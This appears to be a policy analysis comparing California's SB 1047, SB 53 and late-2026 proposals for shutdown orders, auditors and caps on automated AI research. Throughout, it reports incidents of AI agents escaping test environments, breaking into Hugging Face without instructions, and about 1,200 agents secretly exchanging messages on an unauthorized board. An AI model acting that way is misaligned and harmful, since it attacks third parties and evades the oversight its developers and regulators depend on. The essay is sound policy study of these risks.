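SB 1047's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk would not have stopped the test. The ban exempted use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, and the bill was meant to make developers find out whether their models could carry out cyberattacks. The state could have argued that an evaluation is not reasonable if the models can escape, but this would have been much easier to argue after the escape than before it.

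The shutdown duty would have added little, because OpenAI could apparently already stop its models when it knew something was wrong. It had paused another unreleased model that had escaped from its test environment, an incident it disclosed the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI didn't know anything was wrong, so the ability to stop the model was of little use.

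SB 1047's yearly audits would have been more useful. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI could not have excluded those subjects from an SB 1047 audit, because the auditor would have had to report any failure to comply. But the audit might still have come too late, since OpenAI's first one could have been in the autumn of 2026.

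OpenAI would also have faced larger penalties if a violation had led to the break-in. The penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million if the computing power used to train the unreleased model cost $500 million. That risk might have made the company more cautious, but there is no way to measure by how much.

Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argued that SB 1047 would have let California start work on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent losses of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years. That seems about right for audits, which California still did not require in the summer of 2026. As for the attack itself, the evidence suggests at most that the bill would have given OpenAI more reasons to watch its agents closely and the state more ways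 to find out if it didn't.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year. The accusation concerned the duty of developers to comply with their own frameworks, not the incident threshold.

In its new framework, OpenAI promised to give every new model a risk tier in each of the four categories. But Forlini found no tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. According to the Midas Project, that older framework does not cover loss of control, so OpenAI had published no loss-of-control assessment for these models even after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

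OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work and that the Frontier Governance Framework described how its practices fit particular regulations.

This reply would be more convincing if the newer framework only described the older one. If it commits OpenAI to assigning separate tiers, as Forlini reported, a rating under another system does not obviously meet that commitment. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, which could satisfy the duty to comply with the framework, depending on the framework's wording. But SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. Omitting an entire category would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

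The possible fines are small. If a court counted one violation per release, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately, the maximum for the 12 violations would be $12 million. However, the law ties the amount to the severity of the offense, and a court might consider a missing number in a document fairly minor.

The dispute does show that outsiders can help enforce a precise framework. OpenAI had chosen a rule specific enough that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, could check compliance with it from public documents. He could not have done so if the framework had been as vague as the imaginary Juniper's.

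### OpenAI's proposed amendment and Wiener's second thoughts

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering frontier models during training and evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls. Constantin called OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. Although her headline refers to SB 53 as a law OpenAI "once fought," the Assembly committee did not list OpenAI among the bill's opponents in September 2025. OpenAI had openly fought SB 1047.

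The request was notable because duties to monitor and secure models would be substantive duties, the kind Wiener had left out of SB 53.

OpenAI's diagnosis was only partly right. SB 53 already covers some activity before release. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, and the state's incident report form must include whether the incident involved such use. The Hugging Face attack fell outside the loss-of-control category because nobody was hurt, and would have even if OpenAI had already released both models.

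The company's proposed definition of an incident would fix this for similar cases. It covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It would not require an injury, and because it says "could", it would also cover some failed attempts.

Other recent incidents show how narrow the definition is. Four advocacy groups listed several in a lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). In one, an AI agent gained access to an Australian government health database, which OpenAI's wording would clearly cover. In another, an agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. That agent might not have bypassed any security controls or obtained anything confidential, so its developer might not have had to report it. Developers might also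 not have to report agents that hijacked a public website without stealing anything, or that broke into their developer's own systems, since the developer is not a third party.

Wiener's public view of SB 53 also changed over the year. In February he said it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Just after OpenAI's disclosure in July, he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the attack and that critics who had dismissed the risks it addressed as science fiction were wrong.

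Someone can consistently think SB 53 is worth copying and still prefer the bill Newsom vetoed. Wiener was also running for Congress, and the attack gave him a good reason to remind voters of the veto. He was right that the danger was no longer hypothetical. Opponents had asked in 2024 for evidence that advanced models posed serious risks, and a model attacking another company without instructions is evidence of a loss of control. The attack is much weaker evidence that models could cause mass casualties, a risk that was also part of the case for SB 1047.

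Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The office did not defend the veto on its merits, and in the same month Newsom issued the executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had asked for the veto, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still wanted federal regulation, though Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. He proposed an AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident.

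### The attorney general's lawsuit

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleged that the company had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised customers and the public secure test environments and constant monitoring, but did not provide them. Public nuisance law lets the state sue over something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community, such as factory fumes that drift over a town. Bonta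 argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, Boone reported. The caption also includes a request for civil penalties.

Bonta could still use a violation of SB 53 to support his Unfair Competition Law claim, because a business practice is unlawful under that law if it breaks another law. In the complaint's opening paragraphs, he accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies", which sounds much like a breach of SB 53's duty to comply. But those paragraphs do not mention SB 53 or the missing risk tiers.

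Bonta had practical reasons to rely on older laws. The state had already decided that the Hugging Face attack did not require a report. His main aim is to make a developer's testing safer, but SB 53 does not expressly let him ask a court to order that, and its fines are small. Its ban on misleading statements is narrow, so a general promise that tests are secure is easier to challenge under the Unfair Competition Law.

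OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted descriptions of selected incidents.

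The first part of the reply is a weak defense. If every lab knows that its models may escape, an escape is more foreseeable, and a company has more reason to watch for it. OpenAI's defense might be stronger if it could also show that its precautions were as good as its competitors'. A court would have made that comparison under SB 1047.

### How far general law replaces the duty of care

Bonta's argument comes close to the reasonable-care duty that the legislature left out of SB 53. He told reporters that "whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple" and that companies must not build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If he wins, a court could order OpenAI to isolate and monitor its models properly, which is roughly the order he could have sought under SB 1047 if OpenAI had failed to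 take reasonable care.

Bonta would have had a much easier case under SB 1047, which stated the duty of care outright. Under nuisance law, he must first persuade a judge that unsafe AI testing is the kind of interference the law covers. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed one company and perhaps its users. Everyone else faces a risk of future attacks, and OpenAI will presumably argue that such a diffuse risk is not a nuisance.

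The unfair competition claim depends on what OpenAI promised, as far as it rests on deception, so a developer that had said nothing about its test environments would be harder to sue. SB 53 gives companies the same reason to promise little. Bonta could also argue that dangerous testing is an unfair practice regardless of any promise, but "unfair" is at least as vague as "reasonable", the word that critics of SB 1047 had complained about.

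He also had to wait for evidence. SB 1047 would have let him request OpenAI's full protocol and sue over a poor one before any agent escaped. Instead, he sued four months after the attack and was still trying to find out how many similar incidents there had been.

Bonta had one other source of leverage, a binding agreement with OpenAI that has no equivalent for other developers. He signed it when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, and it required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarized a Politico report.

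Neither of his claims is for negligence. Two of the ten counts in the suit Florida filed against OpenAI in June, before the attack, were for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. In California, Hugging Face would be the obvious company to bring such a claim over the break-in, since it suffered the loss. But it may choose not to sue, and a settlement might leave OpenAI's testing unchanged.

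A court order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, whereas SB 1047 would have covered every developer of a covered model. In November, the four advocacy groups tried to close this gap by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together under the Unfair Competition Law. As private plaintiffs, they must show that the unfair practice cost them money or property, which Bonta does not have to do.

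## The return of shutdown and safety requirements, September to December 2026

On September 18, 2026, almost two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom issued an executive order that reconsidered a shutdown requirement. The order followed escapes and cyberattacks by AI agents that summer, and gave the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. He asked them how the state could require a "kill switch", outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the frameworks companies publish under SB 53, and reports on "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

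The order imposed none of these requirements on developers. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported that it only asked experts to consider a shutoff and did not yet require one. Imposing a new duty of this kind on private companies requires a statute.

The order did have an immediate effect inside the state government, as Newsom told agencies to speed up implementation of two laws he had just signed. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess AI models for safety. It became law on September 9, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws help produce qualified auditors, and Newsom had also asked the agencies whether developers should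 have to give those auditors access.

In late October, California legislators questioned AI company executives and experts at a committee hearing, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The agency had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

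### A shutdown order from the state

Under SB 1047, developers would have decided when to shut a model down, and only a court could have forced them to. The agency now proposed letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This power would apply if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story.

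Such an order is useless if the developer cannot carry it out, so the agency also wanted developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. This is stricter than SB 1047, which required the capability but not a demonstration. If Tamarack's stop command missed a third of its servers, the company would have been in breach of SB 1047 from the start, but perhaps nobody would have noticed until it needed the command. A demonstration would probably expose the fault. Developers would also need verified containment protocols.

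The finding that would justify an order is much less clear. The California governor's office's announcement used the terms "dangerous" models and "an emergency" without defining either. SB 1047 at least defined the harms it was meant to prevent, though it left the conditions for a shutdown to each developer.

The power clearly covers models in operation, including copies a company runs only for its own staff. It is harder to tell from the announcement whether it also covers training, although the agency wanted independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It would be strange if evaluators could find a danger during training but the state had to wait for the finished model before acting. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown expressly included training.

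A state order, like the developer's own switch, could stop the copies on Tamarack's servers, but not the 40,000 that people had downloaded or one that a thief had taken abroad.

### Fixed standards in place of reasonable care

The agency also recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, drawing on national and international ones. SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own framework, while SB 1047 would have required each to take reasonable care. A fixed standard would impose a substantive duty, as SB 1047 would have, but officials would weigh the costs and risks once, in advance, instead of leaving that to a court in each case.

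Under SB 1047, nobody could have told Tamarack for certain whether reasonable care required the monitoring system that would add 15 percent to its running costs. A state standard could require monitoring of any agent that can reach the internet. Tamarack would then know whether it needed the system, and the attorney general would only have to check whether the system was running.

But officials may choose the wrong precaution, or choose the right one and fail to update it when models change. A company that has met the standard also has less reason to look for dangers the standard does not mention, whereas a duty of reasonable care covers those too. Anthropic objected in 2024 that an agency with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong things. That objection applies more strongly to fixed standards than to the final text of SB 1047, which only required developers to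 consider official guidance.

The proposal Newsom's administration has recommended looks more like SB 1047 as Wiener introduced it in February 2024 than the milder version Newsom vetoed. The original bill would have required developers without an exemption to follow guidance from a new state division. Legislators removed that power long before the bill reached Newsom.

Its scope does fit Newsom's veto message. He had complained that SB 1047 ignored small, specialized models, and the new baseline would apply to every AI developer. The company that spent $5 million on a model good at designing viruses would now have some duties. A sensible baseline for both that company and OpenAI would be difficult to define, and developers would have to demonstrate shutdown only for large systems.

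### Licensed auditors and faster reports

Under SB 1047, each developer would have hired its own auditor. The agency wanted the state to license auditors and to revoke the license of any that lost its independence or expertise. It also suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies.

Rif Saurous of METR gave a good reason for this at a state Senate hearing in October. He testified that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. At OpenAI's request, METR's own review of the Hugging Face attack had left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. An auditor assigned by the state would have less to lose by refusing such a request.

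Companies would pay a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster. If audits are mandatory, companies cannot respond to the surcharge by buying fewer of them.

Two other recommendations would undo cuts that Wiener made to SB 53 in September 2025. One would restore whistleblower protections for contractors and extend them to former employees. The other would require developers to report more kinds of incidents, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

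A shorter deadline helps only if the developer knows what has happened. OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, so a 48-hour deadline would have involved the state sooner only if it had started with the irregular activity in May.

### A standby power to cap automated AI research

The most novel recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The worry is that each model might build a more capable one faster than people can test them. SB 1047 did not limit this. Its closest provision required developers to consider, in their testing procedures, whether people might use a model to create another dangerous one.

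The agency recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. It also wanted the state to be able to cap such work once it creates a material risk of catastrophe. But it added, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," a sentence that campaigners quote against it.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies also called on the federal government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to a report by IFP, a think tank. Their letter was based on the claims that companies are close to fully automating this research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow it down is a good response. They asked for that option without calling for an immediate slowdown, and the agency proposed roughly the same for California. However,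 the employees wanted it to work across borders, which a state cannot arrange.

### The bills of December 7

Legislators introduced several bills on the first day of the new session, December 7. All of them still have to go through committees.

The broadest bill is AB 1, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Its co-sponsors are the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project, which also backed SB 53. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 rather than replace it, adding what her office calls "substantive requirements" (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

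AB 1 would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. Evaluators chosen by the state would work inside the large developers. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. Officials could also halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

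The trigger here is more definite than in the governor's announcement, because SB 53 already defines a critical safety incident and AB 1 would widen the definition to include losses of control like those of the summer. But the orders depend on an incident, and if evaluators found that an untouched model in a laboratory could help an amateur build a nerve agent, there would be no incident yet for the state to contain. SB 1047 would have banned the release of that model if the risk was unreasonable, whereas Bauer-Kahan's summary describes a duty to assess the risk but no such ban.

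AB 1 would also change which companies have the full set of duties. SB 53 applies them to companies with revenue above $500 million, while AB 1 would apply them to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. A startup with no sales that spends $200 million in a year on a training run would have the full duties under AB 1, as it would have under SB 1047. The change makes sense, since research spending is a better indicator of what a company might build than sales are. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, also reported that the bill would cover more companies and extend to model development.

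Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act with Attorney General Bonta as a sponsor. The bill would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety and advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. It would also cap the share of computing power that developers devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model to train others, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the cap and the waiting period every three months. Becker expected the bill to apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name.

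A day later, the same outlet described the bill differently. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the office could impose limits only after certain findings, such as that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could then restrict automated research, delay the internal use of new models, or make developers spend a set percentage of their computing power on reducing risk. A power that depends on such findings would be close to the November report, whereas a cap that applies from the start would go well beyond it.

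In either form, a cap on the share of computing power would also let a company do more automated research by buying more chips. If Tamarack has 100,000 chips and may use 20 percent of them for automated research, buying another 100,000 would raise its limit from 20,000 chips to 40,000. The quarterly reviews could correct for this, but only if the office looks at totals as well as percentages. The office would also have to decide what counts as automated research. A model that designs and runs its own training experiments clearly counts, but one that fixes a bug in an engineer's training code is a harder case.

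McNerney introduced two bills. One would temporarily pause development of recursive self-improvement, and the other would require continuous oversight of AI development by the outside evaluators that an earlier law established. The bills appear to be the package KTVU described, which also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. A shutdown plan is closer to SB 1047's approach than an emergency order is, because the developer prepares the plan and would presumably carry it out.

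The table sets the main proposals beside SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, final text | Proposals of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must have the capability; only a court could order its use | November report: developer demonstrates the capability, and the state can order a shutdown. AB 1: emergency orders from the Office of Emergency Services |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care; no release at an unreasonable risk | November report: baseline standards set by the state. AB 1: risk assessment before internal use and release |
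| Outside checks | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | November report: licensed auditors, perhaps assigned by officials. AB 1: state-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | November report: 48 hours. AB 1: 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Automated AI research | Covered only in the testing procedure | November report: standby power to cap it. Becker: cap or conditional limits. McNerney: temporary pause |

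### Industry and the missing triggers

The largest developers have resisted much less than in 2024. In August, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's earlier working group, said the company was encouraged by the November report's treatment of independent evaluation. Several industry leaders had also endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

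Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post for companies' risk officers, made the more pointed, practical criticism that a legislature can authorize a shutdown in one sentence, but someone must also know what evidence justifies it, who may act, and whether the procedure works. Businesses that depend on a model have the most to lose. A hospital that uses Tamarack's model to schedule operations could lose it in the middle of the day because an official misread a test report.

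The proposals partly answer this. A required demonstration would show whether the procedure works, and AB 1 names the office that may act. It is still unclear what evidence would justify a shutdown, partly because of careless drafting and partly because legislators have no standard to copy. Researchers at RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and noted that companies' own safety frameworks differ on how to escalate. Legislators could still write some of the easier cases into law, such as an agent that is attacking outside computers and that its developer cannot stop within an hour. They could also revive SB 1047's instruction to consider critical infrastructure during a shutdown.

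Becker acknowledged that he was still working out the cost of independent evaluation. Evaluators who work inside a company all year will cost more than SB 1047's annual audit, though the sum may still be modest for a company spending over $100 million a year on research.

An October opinion piece, Santa Monica Daily Press' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), criticized the shutdown idea as insufficient. It called for rules on what companies let AI agents do without asking. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. A company that does not know its agents are coordinating has no reason to shut them down, so limiting their permissions beforehand may prevent more harm. This is a sound argument for an additional rule, but the state would still want a shutdown power for when those limits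 fail.

### Campaigners for an immediate cap

AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the website of a grassroots campaign, supports the November recommendations except the decision to hold the research cap in reserve. The campaigners argue that AI advances faster than government, so it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear.

The agency's answer is the standby power, which would let the state act without passing a new law. This would shorten the delay considerably but not remove it, because officials would still have to find that a material risk of catastrophe exists, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake would probably contest that finding in court.

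Legislators would have to guess at the right level for an immediate cap, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of their computing power they now use for automated research. A 50 percent cap would do nothing if every lab is at 30 percent, while a 5 percent cap might stop useful safety research along with the rest. Becker's monthly reports could supply the missing figures within a few months. Requiring disclosure immediately and setting a date for the first cap would address much of the campaigners' concern.

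### Preemption and the federal bills

Congress could still override whatever California passes. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and displace state AI laws. The draft is less one-sided than the moratorium Congress rejected in 2025, which would have blocked state rules without putting any safety duty in their place. In California, it would replace SB 53 with a federal version of the duty that Wiener left out of that law.

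The usual case for preemption still rests on uniform rules and federal expertise, as OpenAI's did in 2024. Newsom replied that Congress and President Trump should adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A floor would let states go further than the national minimum, which protects against a weak federal law but gives up some of the uniformity that companies want. Bonta was "not holding [his] breath" for Congress to pass anything like Becker's bill.

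By early December the debate in Congress had shifted in the states' favor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. It has a Republican sponsor, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If a later compromise combined such a delay with immediate preemption, California would have no rules of its own until the federal ones took effect.

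Trump objects to any slowdown. He has cited competition from China and called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", Kuang reported. Nick Maduros, who heads the Government Operations Agency, replied that safety and innovation are "two sides of the same coin". That answer is too simple for the proposed cap on research, which is meant to slow some work. It suits the other proposals better, since proving that a model can be stopped should hardly threaten a company's lead.

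Newsom also overstated his contrast with Washington when he accused Trump of leaving regulation to the companies. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. According to Hashim and colleagues, MONITOR's requirement of approval before release would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. These federal measures weaken the case for state legislation only a little, because an administration can drop a practice much more easily than a statute.

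### No special session, and a new governor

In September, Newsom raised the possibility of calling a special session, in which the governor summons the legislature to consider particular subjects. He does not appear to have called one. Campaigners were still asking for one after the November report came out, and legislators introduced their bills when the regular session opened.

The choice affects how soon any new duty could apply. In a regular session, the state constitution bars action on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction unless three quarters of the house agree to waive the rule. For the December 7 bills, that day falls in early January. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted to make it effective immediately. A law from a special session that ended just before Christmas could have been in force by the end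 of March.

Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will almost certainly decide whether to sign or veto these bills. Becerra has promised early legislation on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", Lost Coast Outpost reported. The sponsors of SB 1047 had no such promise from Newsom in 2024. Becerra's promise covers the two proposals that are easiest to defend after the summer's attacks, but not state safety standards, evaluators inside companies or a cap on automated research. He could keep it by signing a much narrower bill than AB 1.
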